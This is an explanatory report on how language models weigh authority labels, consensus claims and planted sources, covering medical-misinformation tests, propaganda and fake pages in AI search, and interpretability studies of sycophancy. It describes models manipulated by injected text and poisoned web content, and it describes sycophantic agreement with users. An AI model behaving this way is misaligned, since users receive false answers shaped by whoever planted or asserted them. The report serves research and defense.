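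Other researchers have found the same gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a claim with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when the correct interval would be more than 50 times wider. Claude Opus 4.5 caught this error every time when asked to review the claim by itself. The researchers then put the claim into a workplace chat in which three other people disagreed with it. There, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of the method increased the claim's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Instructions to check the numbers didn't solve the problem, because models that became more suspicious of the impossible statistics also became more suspicious of the valid ones.

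In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested 12 models on problems that included logic puzzles, whose solutions are simple to check. The models correctly rejected invalid puzzle solutions when asked to judge them, but then adopted 93% to 100% of the same solutions when they were presented as outside evidence.

### What a good response to a label would be

A label should affect an answer only to the extent that it indicates how reliable the source is on the question. A physician's opinion deserves more weight on a drug than on a contract. Models appear to register this difference. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), an internal measure of the user's expertise was higher when the user's stated profession matched the question. A label that doesn't indicate what the source knows, such as "verified source" in Kumar and Chopra's prompts,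 should have little effect.

A track record should usually count for more than a title. Goldman considers it perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) shows that a model can use a track record well. Each of its 324 scenarios requires three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts state the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B. Real prompts rarely state such numbers, so models probably do worse outside the test.

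Models need to react to the record, and by the right amount. Chu and Huang gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in how the partner had performed or how its results arose. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision in exactly the pairs where it should have, but it made the best decision in both histories in only 86% of pairs. In one case it bought extra protection after the partner had succeeded, when the basic contract would have been cheaper, and bought even more than it needed after a failure.

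A label should also change the answer less often when the model can check the answer itself. Suppose a physician is right 95% of the time on four-option questions, which by the formula above gives her endorsement a ratio of 57. If a model gave her answer a 20% probability before hearing from her, it should raise that to 93%. But if the question is a dose calculation, and the model has worked it out twice and gives her figure only a 0.1% probability, her endorsement should raise that to about 5%, so the model should keep its own answer. She is equally reliable in both cases, but the model has much better evidence of its own about the dose.

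Models tend to give their own initial probabilities too little weight. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, a model following Bayes' rule would have given them a weight of 1, but the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a model that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of its own answer behaves as if they were about 6 to 1. This hurts a strong model more than a weak one, and the researchers found that the same advice could help weaker models and harm stronger ones.

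In the dose example, a good response would be to repeat the calculation, since a respected source's disagreement is a reason to look for a mistake. If the model gets the same result, it should give that figure and tell the user that it differs from the physician's.

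## False claims in medical notes, web pages and shared feeds

The physician in that example gives her opinion in one line of a prompt. In real use, a model is more likely to encounter a wrong answer inside a longer document, such as a hospital note full of correct instructions, or on a web page among other search results. Tests with such material show how often models accept false claims, but they make it harder to tell why.

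### One false recommendation in a hospital note

In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether models notice false medical advice. In its announcement *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system behind the study, describes three kinds of material. The table shows how often models accepted the false claims when given a neutrally worded prompt.

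| Material | Source of the false claims | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real hospital discharge notes | Two physicians added one false recommendation to each note | 46.1% |
| Online health discussions | Physicians chose 140 myths from more than 760 posts | 8.9% |
| Short clinical cases | Physicians checked 300 invented cases that contained false claims | Low |

HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* gives an overall rate of 31.7% for 158,000 neutral prompts. That average depends on how many prompts used each kind of material, so the rate for each kind is more informative.

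One altered note included advice for patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted it. A patient who drank milk instead of going to an emergency room could die. Some of the other inserted advice, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a laboratory test, would probably do little harm.

The models missed these claims even though they were prompted to look for mistakes. Science-Based Medicine quotes one neutral prompt, which instructed the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect. A model might miss more when it is only summarizing a note, because that task doesn't explicitly require checking for errors.

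Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) both give more than a million prompts, but Mount Sinai mentions nine models and Reuters 20. A Lancet commentary, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Both prompt counts could be right. Omar and colleagues presented each case once in neutral wording and ten times with a fallacious argument, so 158,000 neutral prompts become about 1.74 million in total. Asking separately about false claims and fallacies doubles that to about 3.48 million.

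The models differed widely in how many false claims they accepted. In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports 10.6% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Models with extra medical training often did worse than general ones. MediPhi, one of the medical models, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

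MediPhi's result shows a weakness in the test. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, every prompt contained misinformation, so a model that called all advice false would have scored perfectly. A test with only wrong endorsements has the same weakness, because a model can score perfectly by ignoring every endorsement.

These rates are also a poor guide to current models, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025. Omar suggests using the dataset to check whether each new generation passes on fewer false claims.

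### Clinical style and appeals to popularity

The gap between hospital notes and Reddit posts may reflect differences in the claims as well as in style. The physicians made up the false recommendations in the notes, so no website had debunked them, and many sound like ordinary advice. The online myths included a medical use for rectal garlic, and models had probably seen corrections of many such myths in training. Dennstädt and Science-Based Medicine both attribute the gap largely to style, arguing that formal clinical language makes a false claim more convincing, but a model that ignored style could still have accepted more of the claims in the notes.

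Some extra trust in hospital notes is reasonable, because most of what clinicians write in them is sound. To measure the effect of style alone, a tester has to put the same claims in both formats, as Luo and colleagues did when they wrote one wrong answer in three styles.

Surprisingly, eight of the ten fallacious arguments either lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. When the prompt said that many people supported a recommendation, acceptance fell from 31.7% to 11.9%. The two exceptions were a warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences, which raised acceptance to 34%, and an expert's endorsement, which raised it to 34.6% according to Medical Brief.

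In the earlier tests with invented participants, models usually shifted toward the answer attributed to the majority. Here a reported majority may have had the opposite effect because doctors rarely justify a treatment by its popularity, while people who spread health myths often do. If so, an appeal to popularity is a good reason to doubt a medical claim.

The appeal to popularity may also have made the models suspicious in general. They recognized more than 80% of the fallacious arguments but also reported fallacies in up to 62% of the neutral prompts. Without true recommendations for comparison, we can't tell whether the appeal helped the models distinguish true recommendations from false ones or only made them reject more.

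The small rise after an expert's endorsement may come from the wording of the question rather than from the expert. The neutral prompt asked whether the advice contained anything incorrect, but the endorsement prompt asked whether the statement was correct. A model with a slight tendency to answer "yes" would reject the advice in the first case and accept it in the second. This tendency could produce a three-point rise by itself, although it can't explain why appeals to popularity lowered acceptance.

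### False pages in AI search

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked consumer chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

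A less reassuring July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models, using claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organization that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% directly refuted them. One model, from the French company Mistral, confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in cryptocurrency mining at state power plants, and cited the foundation as its source.

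The two tests used different claims and scoring, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The 31% matters most for consensus claims, because a reader who doesn't know where a claim came from can't discount it. Propagandists can also make one source look like many. NewsGuard reported in early 2025 that a Russian network called Pravda was flooding the web with Kremlin narratives so that language models would repeat them. Grouping pages by origin, as with copied news reports, would make such a network count as one source.

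Companies do something similar to sell products. In his interview with Scientific American, Germain mentions a study of what ChatGPT cites when asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Germain also found answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online.

Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled by Germain's hot dog ranking, and that other chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying that it was not satire, which seemed to remove their doubts. That line should have made almost no difference, since a hoaxer can write it as easily as an honest author can.

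Language models show the same weakness with medical claims. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, and she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. The preprints thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one said it was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some scientists also cited the preprints.

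As with the rock-eating joke, almost nobody else had written about bixonimania or the hot dog contest, so the chatbots found no page that contradicted the false one. What they learned in training could have helped more with the disease than with the contest, because medical textbooks would probably mention an eye disease caused by ordinary screen use, while a real hot dog contest could easily be missing from the training data.

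A source can also mislead through the facts it selects. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who found that leading chatbots cite partisan websites when voters ask about candidates. Such a site can misrepresent a candidate even if every sentence on it is true.

### A rumor assembled from true posts

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how far true statements can mislead a model. They used Twitter posts about six real events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the siege of a café in Sydney. For each of 1,090 rumors, a group of language-model agents arranged true information into a short feed that suggested the rumor without stating it. Another model read the feed and reported its conclusions, then saw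 the rumor for the first time and said whether the feed supported it.

One feed said that a police officer was present near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack, and a later post in the feed reported his death. The model reading it accepted the claim that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another case, a model read that somebody had counted 13 people at the café and accepted the claim that there were 13 hostages.

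Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumors. Some rumors were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was not always a factual mistake, but the models were still wrong to treat the feed as sufficient evidence. The feeds had also gone through several rounds of revision. For the Charlie Hebdo rumors, feeds from the full procedure persuaded models 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for feeds from a single prompt, so an ordinary news feed would probably mislead models less often. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and several were small.

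Each model judged every rumor five times in separate runs, as if five analysts had read the same feed. Under a majority vote, the system still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. Voting corrects mistakes only if most of the votes are right. If each of the five runs had an independent 70% chance of accepting a rumor, a majority would accept it 84% of the time. The actual rates stayed close to those of single runs, as one would expect if the five runs usually gave the same verdict. Better voting couldn't have solved this, because none of the runs had any evidence from outside the feed.

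Another language model, acting as a judge, received the original feed and the five reports but did little better, accepting 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumors. It could have detected from the feed that no post established the claim, but the reports supplied plausible explanations for the missing step, often with high confidence. The judge had only 14 billion parameters, so a stronger model might have caught more of these errors.

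If the system passed on its result as "five analysts agree", the next agent would receive a consensus claim backed by only one feed. The posts were all different and all true, so removing copies or fact-checking each post wouldn't help. The system has to check whether the posts establish the conclusion. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a rumor that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals make the rumor plausible, but a post quoting the airport's official notice would establish it.

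They built a monitor that looks for a post of the second kind and warns the agent when a feed strongly suggests a claim but contains no such post. On a sample of 158 rumors and 80 true claims, the monitor raised the accuracy of four models by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. The gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points in a version with fictional names and newly written feeds.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Along with the warning, the agents got a new option to answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumor. An agent that never accepted a claim would have scored 66%. The agents with the monitor did best in the version with fictional names, where they scored 68.3% to 76.8%. In the original version, the monitor found a post establishing the claim for only 38.8% of the true claims. It looks for one decisive post, so it misses conclusions that several posts support together.

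### Inserted text in group statements

Sometimes a language model writes the consensus claim itself, for example when it summarizes what a group of citizens thinks. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested whether one participant could distort such a summary. It used opinions that people in the UK had written in small groups on policy questions such as the minimum wage. Several models summarized each group's view, then summarized it again after a manipulative text replaced one of the opinions. Some of these texts cited invented experts or statistics, while others contained orders to the model or claims that agreement was impossible.

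With no defense, the inserted text changed the position in Llama 3.1 8B's statement in 57.9% of cases. Appeals to invented experts could change the result, but they had less effect than direct orders. The appeals also contained demands, so the experiment can't show how much of their effect came from mentioning experts.

Ambiguous statements were the easiest to change. Texts in favor of a policy turned 79.2% of them into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had originally opposed the policy. Part of this effect might not come from manipulation, because in a group of about five people with evenly split opinions, replacing one honest opinion with another can also change the majority. A tester could measure this by replacing the same opinion with an ordinary one that takes the same side as the manipulative text.

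The results of the defenses suggest that the model was bad at working out what the majority thought even without the inserted text. A detector removed 99.3% of the inserted texts without removing any genuine opinions, yet the rate of changed statements fell only to 47.7%. Summarizing each opinion in a fixed format and training the model to count positions before writing lowered the rate to 20.2%. But these defenses also changed about 15% of the statements when nobody had inserted anything.

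### Finding out why a model accepted a claim

These tests reveal failures that a one-line endorsement can't produce, such as a false conclusion drawn from true posts. They also show how well models perform when a search finds only one page on a subject. But developers need to know a failure's cause to fix it, and the cause is hard to isolate in realistic material because authority, style, plausibility and gaps in the model's knowledge often change together. A discharge note, for example, differs from a Reddit myth in all four.

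A follow-up test can vary them one at a time. The table shows how to do this with medical recommendations.

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the stated author is a physician or a patient | The recommendation and its wording |
| Style | Whether the wording is clinical or conversational | The recommendation and its stated author |
| Plausibility | Whether physicians find the recommendation believable at first sight | The author, the style and how well the model knows the subject |
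| Gaps in knowledge | Whether the model judges the recommendation correctly without any document | The author, the style and the physicians' ratings |

The first two comparisons can use the same recommendation in every version, but the last two need many recommendations, because a tester can't change a claim's plausibility or familiarity by editing the document around it. Plausibility and familiarity are also hard to separate, because false advice often sounds most believable on the subjects least familiar to the model.

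Every version should include both correct and false recommendations so that the developer can work out whether trusting a physician's name or a clinical style helps on balance. In medicine, the developer also has to decide how many correct recommendations a model may question to catch a false one that could kill a patient.

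## Deference to sources and agreement with users inside the model

Developers already train models against sycophancy, and they need to know whether this training also makes a model more careful about agreeing with documents. If the same internal process produces both kinds of agreement, reducing one should reduce the other, but training a model to resist its users could also make it reject correct sources. If the processes are separate, a model could do well on every sycophancy test and still believe any web page whose text describes it as verified.

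### The same wrong answer from a source and from a user

Kumar and Chopra compared the two behaviors on trivia questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Some prompts included a note attributing the wrong answer to "the verified source". In others, the user endorsed the same wrong answer, claiming to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure". In seven of the eight models, the source's note flipped between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok 4.20) of correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points each endorsement added to the share of wrong answers in five of the models.

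| Model | Verified source | User |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The user's claim had about 85% as much effect as the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75% as much in OLMo-3.1. The two claims had similar effects in OLMo-2.

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 would both have passed a sycophancy test here, yet both often followed the source, so a sycophancy test alone isn't enough. But the prompts differ in wording as well as speaker, and "verified" claims more reliability than "pretty sure".

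Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up only 0.6% of its correct answers to the source. It was right on about 97% of the questions without help, so this test can't show whether it would also reject a useful correction.

Stronger wording generally had more effect. About 13% of Gemma 4's answers were wrong when the note said "one source" suggested the wrong answer, 21% when it said the answer was "strongly suggested", and 66% to 67% when it called the source verified.

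*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' claims of expertise had little effect. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen reply that this experiment described general skill levels instead of recognized professions, and often paired these descriptions with unrelated questions.

### How to compute and remove a direction

These results can't show whether the two behaviors come from the same process, because separate processes can have effects of similar size. Kumar and Chopra therefore examined the open models' *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. They looked for an activation direction, a pattern in these numbers that typically appears when a source endorses an answer. The calculation has four steps:

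1. Give the model many questions with no endorsement and record its activations at one layer and one position in the text.
2. Repeat this with a verified source endorsing the wrong answer.
3. Average each set of activations and subtract the first average from the second. Details specific to individual questions mostly cancel out, which leaves the typical effect of the endorsement.
4. Divide the result by its length. This gives a direction v with length 1.

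Using the user's claim in the second step gives a user direction. To remove a direction from an activation h, the researchers calculate

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

The dot product h·v, the sum of the products of matching numbers in h and v, measures how far h extends along v. The number α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. For example, if h is (5, 5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 7. Subtracting 7 times v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves most of the information in place. Mammen and colleagues used a similar subtraction in their tests of expert labels.

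Kumar and Chopra computed an "authority direction" from both correct and incorrect source endorsements and added it while the models processed prompts that contained no endorsement. At the most effective settings, this flipped 16% of correct answers in Qwen3.5 and 59% in OLMo-3.1. A harmless factual note of similar length flipped at most 3% in any model.

This shows that the direction can change answers, but not that the model normally uses it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found directions that almost perfectly distinguished high-authority from low-authority claims about states and countries, but changing the activations along them at a single layer had almost no effect on the answers.

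### Removing each direction separately

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses a test from cognitive science called double dissociation. Two processes count as distinct if either can be impaired while the other stays intact. Kumar and Chopra applied the same logic by removing each direction from prompts with a wrong source and from prompts with a wrong user. The table gives the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

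| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5, removing the user direction mainly affected agreement with users, and removing the source direction mainly affected deference to sources. Removing the user direction would therefore have seemed to fix sycophancy, even though most of the deference to sources remained. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction made the model agree slightly more with users who were wrong.

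OLMo-3.1 fits the pattern less well. Removing its source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing its user direction did. In this model, a remedy for deference to sources would also have reduced agreement with users, but a remedy aimed at users would have left deference to sources unchanged.

### Why nearly parallel directions can act differently

These differences are surprising because the source and user directions are almost parallel. The angle between them is about 24 degrees in Qwen3.5 (cosine 0.914) and about 6 degrees in GPT-OSS (cosine 0.995).

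To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first represents whether somebody has endorsed an answer, and the second represents who did. A source's endorsement changes the activation by (10, 2) and a user's by (10, −2), which gives a cosine of 0.92. Removing the source direction reduces the source's change to (0, 0). It leaves about (0.8, −3.8) of the user's change, so the first number almost disappears and the second nearly doubles in size. If later layers rely heavily on the second number, the source loses its influence but the user keeps much of theirs, or even gains some, as in GPT-OSS.

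Kumar and Chopra suggest a similar explanation, in which a large shared part registers an endorsement and a small part depends on who made it. They call this an interpretation because they didn't isolate the shared part.

The researchers tested the small part of an endorsement's effect that differs between sources and users. They subtracted the average effect of a user's endorsement from that of a source's, removed what the two had in common, and used the result to shift the activations for the endorsement without changing the prompt. Shifting a source's claim toward the user's pattern closed 55% to 61% of the gap between agreement with sources and agreement with users in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1. The opposite shift made the models agree more with users.

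This is stronger evidence than the removals, because the researchers fixed the settings before testing them on 512 new questions per model. But in the prompts they called one speaker "a verified expert source" and the other just "the user", so the shift may reflect the speakers' claimed reliability as well as their identity.

### Exceptions and possible costs

The method failed to separate the two behaviors in OLMo-2. As a control, the researchers removed a direction that distinguishes a model's usual assistant persona from role-play. This barely affected the three models in the table, but it lowered OLMo-2's agreement with wrong sources by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did (65.9). The effect of removing the source direction in OLMo-2 may therefore have little to do with sources.

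Gemma 4 often followed the verified source, but removing the model's authority direction lowered its agreement with wrong sources only from 58.7% to 55.8%. The direction seems to represent the presence of an endorsement without controlling whether the model follows it.

Removing the authority direction worked best in Qwen3.5, where agreement with wrong sources fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. Agreement fell only from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS and from 83.4% to 64.0% in OLMo-3.1. Some of the recovered answers were also doubtful. For example, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then gave the correct year, 1961, after an answer marker, and the scoring software counted the answer as correct.

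The source direction also had some effect outside the original trivia format. When the endorsement appeared in a document presented as retrieved, removing this direction lowered the share of wrong answers by 22 to 31 percentage points in four models. The researchers wrote these documents into the prompt, so the test didn't involve a real search. It also didn't involve an agent acting on the answer.

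To check for side effects, they tested each model on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and 200 school math problems. They detected no loss of accuracy, but the samples were too small to rule out a loss of roughly 6 to 14 points, depending on the model.

Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the altered models still benefit from correct sources, which is the biggest gap. Exams without endorsements can't measure this. There is reason to expect some harm, since the authority direction comes partly from correct endorsements.

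### Why an averaged direction failed on medical questions

Joswin and colleagues gave three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters four-option medical exam questions, followed by a hint that a physician thought a particular letter was correct. For each question on which the hint changed a correct answer, they calculated how the hint had changed the model's activation. Adding that change to the activation on the same question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average change over many questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction.

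They conclude that the effect of authority is too closely tied to each question for a single direction to capture it. The experiment's design could also explain the result. They recorded activations at a late layer, at the last token before the model gave its answer. The change there probably includes a tendency to answer with the letter the hint names, such as "B" or "D", and these tendencies cancel out in the average. Without the hint, the model also has no information about which of the three wrong options the physician named, so even a perfect "trust the source" direction wouldn't reliably reproduce the flip. Kumar and Chopra's questions had only one wrong option.

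This doesn't explain the result of a second test, in which a medical student or resident had already named the wrong letter. Joswin and colleagues added the average difference between a physician's hint and a first-year student's, and again found almost no effect. The model's answer may already be fixed by that late layer.

The size of the change and the number of layers may also matter. Shih and colleagues used false claims about colors, such as purple grass, and compared confident statements with unverified rumors. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the average difference at one layer raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 14% to 76%. Swapping the naturally occurring values along the direction between matched prompts closed 68% of the gap between confident claims and rumors when done at eight layers, and less when done at one. Joswin and colleagues added the average difference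 at its normal size, at one layer.

A direction may also work poorly on a new subject. The direction that Shih and colleagues derived from colors closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for one derived from such questions. But Kumar and Chopra's trivia direction affected answers to questions about everyday physical tasks, so changing the subject doesn't always prevent a direction from working. Finding the cause of this difference would require using both methods on the same models and questions.

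Joswin and colleagues also argue that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained classifiers to identify the correct answer's letter from the model's activations. On questions where Gemma 2 9B's answer flipped, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%. That is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting the hinted letter instead.

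The model may keep the relevant knowledge and still choose the wrong answer, so it seems too strong to conclude that the knowledge was erased. In one example, Gemma correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's urine would contain little bicarbonate, then followed the physician and chose an option with high bicarbonate.

### How much the two behaviors share

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a shared process. It argues that models agree with a user's factual mistake mostly because they give too much weight to a statement in the context, not because they make a special effort to please the user. The study tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with endorsements from users and from credible sources such as experts and textbooks. Half of the endorsements were correct answers to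 questions that the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look better on a test of sycophancy alone, but that test would not show how many good corrections it rejects.

Instructions against sycophancy had a similar drawback. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources, and this reduction was closely correlated with the reduction in agreement with users.

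Shapira and colleagues tested whether models were seeking approval by telling them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that the models were deliberately trying to please the user in that conversation, but training for approval could still have created a habit that persists when the user won't see the answer.

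The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models. Using only examples in which the models had given in to users, they identified 1,000 of the billions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and set them to zero. The table shows how much this reduced an endorsement's effect on the log odds of the endorsed answer.

| Endorsement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
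| Wrong answer from a user | 35% | 42% |
| Correct answer from a reliable source | 53% | 25% |

In Llama, the change weakened useful corrections even more than it weakened sycophancy. Other abilities, such as reading comprehension and learning from examples in the prompt, changed little, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain these effects.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only endorsements from reliable sources, 30% of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original set. Two selections based on different examples of sycophancy shared 70% and 85%, so a complete match wasn't possible. The overlap is therefore partial, but well above the roughly 1% shared by a selection based on recalling facts.

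Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, provide further evidence that deference to sources and agreement with users overlap inside the model. They found a direction that shifts a model between relying on its stored knowledge and relying on a statement in its context, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". The statements had no speaker or credentials attached. Shifting models toward the context along this direction also helped them use retrieved documents, remember earlier conversations and follow rules. Suppressing this general tendency to rely on context could therefore make a model worse at many tasks that depend on its prompt.

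These findings are compatible with Kumar and Chopra's if the two behaviors share a process for using statements in the context but each also has parts of its own. How much they share may depend on the model. Baez and colleagues found that the directions for agreeing with users' false claims and agreeing with their opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreement and flattery had separate internal patterns, so reducing one need not reduce the other.

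None of these experiments trained a model against sycophancy, so they can't show how such training affects deference to sources. A developer can measure this by testing a model before and after the training with correct and wrong endorsements, attributing each one once to the user and once to a source. If the model still follows wrong sources as often as before, the training has addressed only half of the problem. If it also accepts fewer correct answers from reliable sources, its better sycophancy score is partly misleading, because the model has become more stubborn.

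## Training a model to give consensus claims the right weight

The goal of training is *calibrated deference*, which means trusting a source as much as its reliability on the question warrants. No model can reject every false endorsement and accept every true one. If a source is right 90% of the time and the model has no evidence of its own, the model should follow the source, even though it will be wrong one time in ten.

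### The weight that training data teach

Suppose a source answers yes/no questions and is right in a share r of them, whichever answer is correct. Its "yes" then has probability r if the answer is yes and 1 − r if the answer is no, so the likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r). Logarithms turn the multiplication of odds into addition:

log odds after the endorsement = log odds before + log(r/(1 − r))

The last term is the weight that the endorsement deserves.

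| How often the source is right | Weight | What a 20% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 37% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 69% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 96% |

A model that learns to predict the right answers to prompts with endorsements will learn roughly how much weight the endorsements deserve in those prompts. In Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts, the reported experts were right half the time, so training on those prompts would teach a model to ignore experts.

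Training only on wrong endorsements is worse. With r = 0, the best weight is infinitely negative, so the model learns to choose whichever answer the source rejects. On yes/no questions, an attacker could then control the model by endorsing the opposite of the answer he wants. A developer can accidentally create such data by taking questions the model already answers correctly and adding endorsements of other answers, as testers do to measure the flip rate.

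### Scoring probabilities

The training also has to reward the right degree of confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose a source that is right 70% of the time says yes, and the model knows nothing else. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.01 when the source is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. If it gives 0.7, the average falls to 0.21.

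| Probability the model gives | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 70% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The best score in each column is where the model's probability equals the source's reliability. For any probability q, the average score is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

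The model can't change r(1 − r), and (q − r)² is smallest when q = r. A scoring rule that gives its best average score to the true probability is called *proper*.

Some natural-looking rewards lack this property. If the reward is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, a model facing the 70% source earns 0.58 on average by saying 0.7 and 0.70 by saying 1, so it learns to be certain. A reward for choosing the right answer doesn't distinguish a probability of 0.51 from 0.99, so it can teach a model when to switch answers but not how confident to be.

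Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome, is a proper scoring rule. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that language models already train on it when they learn to predict the next word. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to give consensus claims the right weight if the examples contain the right mix of true and false endorsements.

The training examples must also let the model tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. If half the endorsements come from sources that are right 90% of the time and half from sources that are right 50% of the time, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them, the model can do no better than treat every source as 70% reliable. Its average Brier score is then 0.21. With a track record in each prompt, it could lower that score to 0.17.

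### Changing the prompt

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest method because it requires no training and, unlike removing an activation direction, no access to the model's internals. But the same wording can help one model and hurt another, as happened with the instruction to count each source once.

Zhang and colleagues tested four additions to the prompt, each inserted just before the question, in scenarios where two sources conflicted and one had the better track record. The first was irrelevant filler. The second restated the facts about each source's record, the quality and origin of its evidence, and the timing of events. The third arranged the same facts in a ledger organized by source. The fourth added to the ledger a general rule to consider reliability, evidence quality, independence and timing, and not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support.

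The table shows the effect of swapping the two track records on the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| With filler | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
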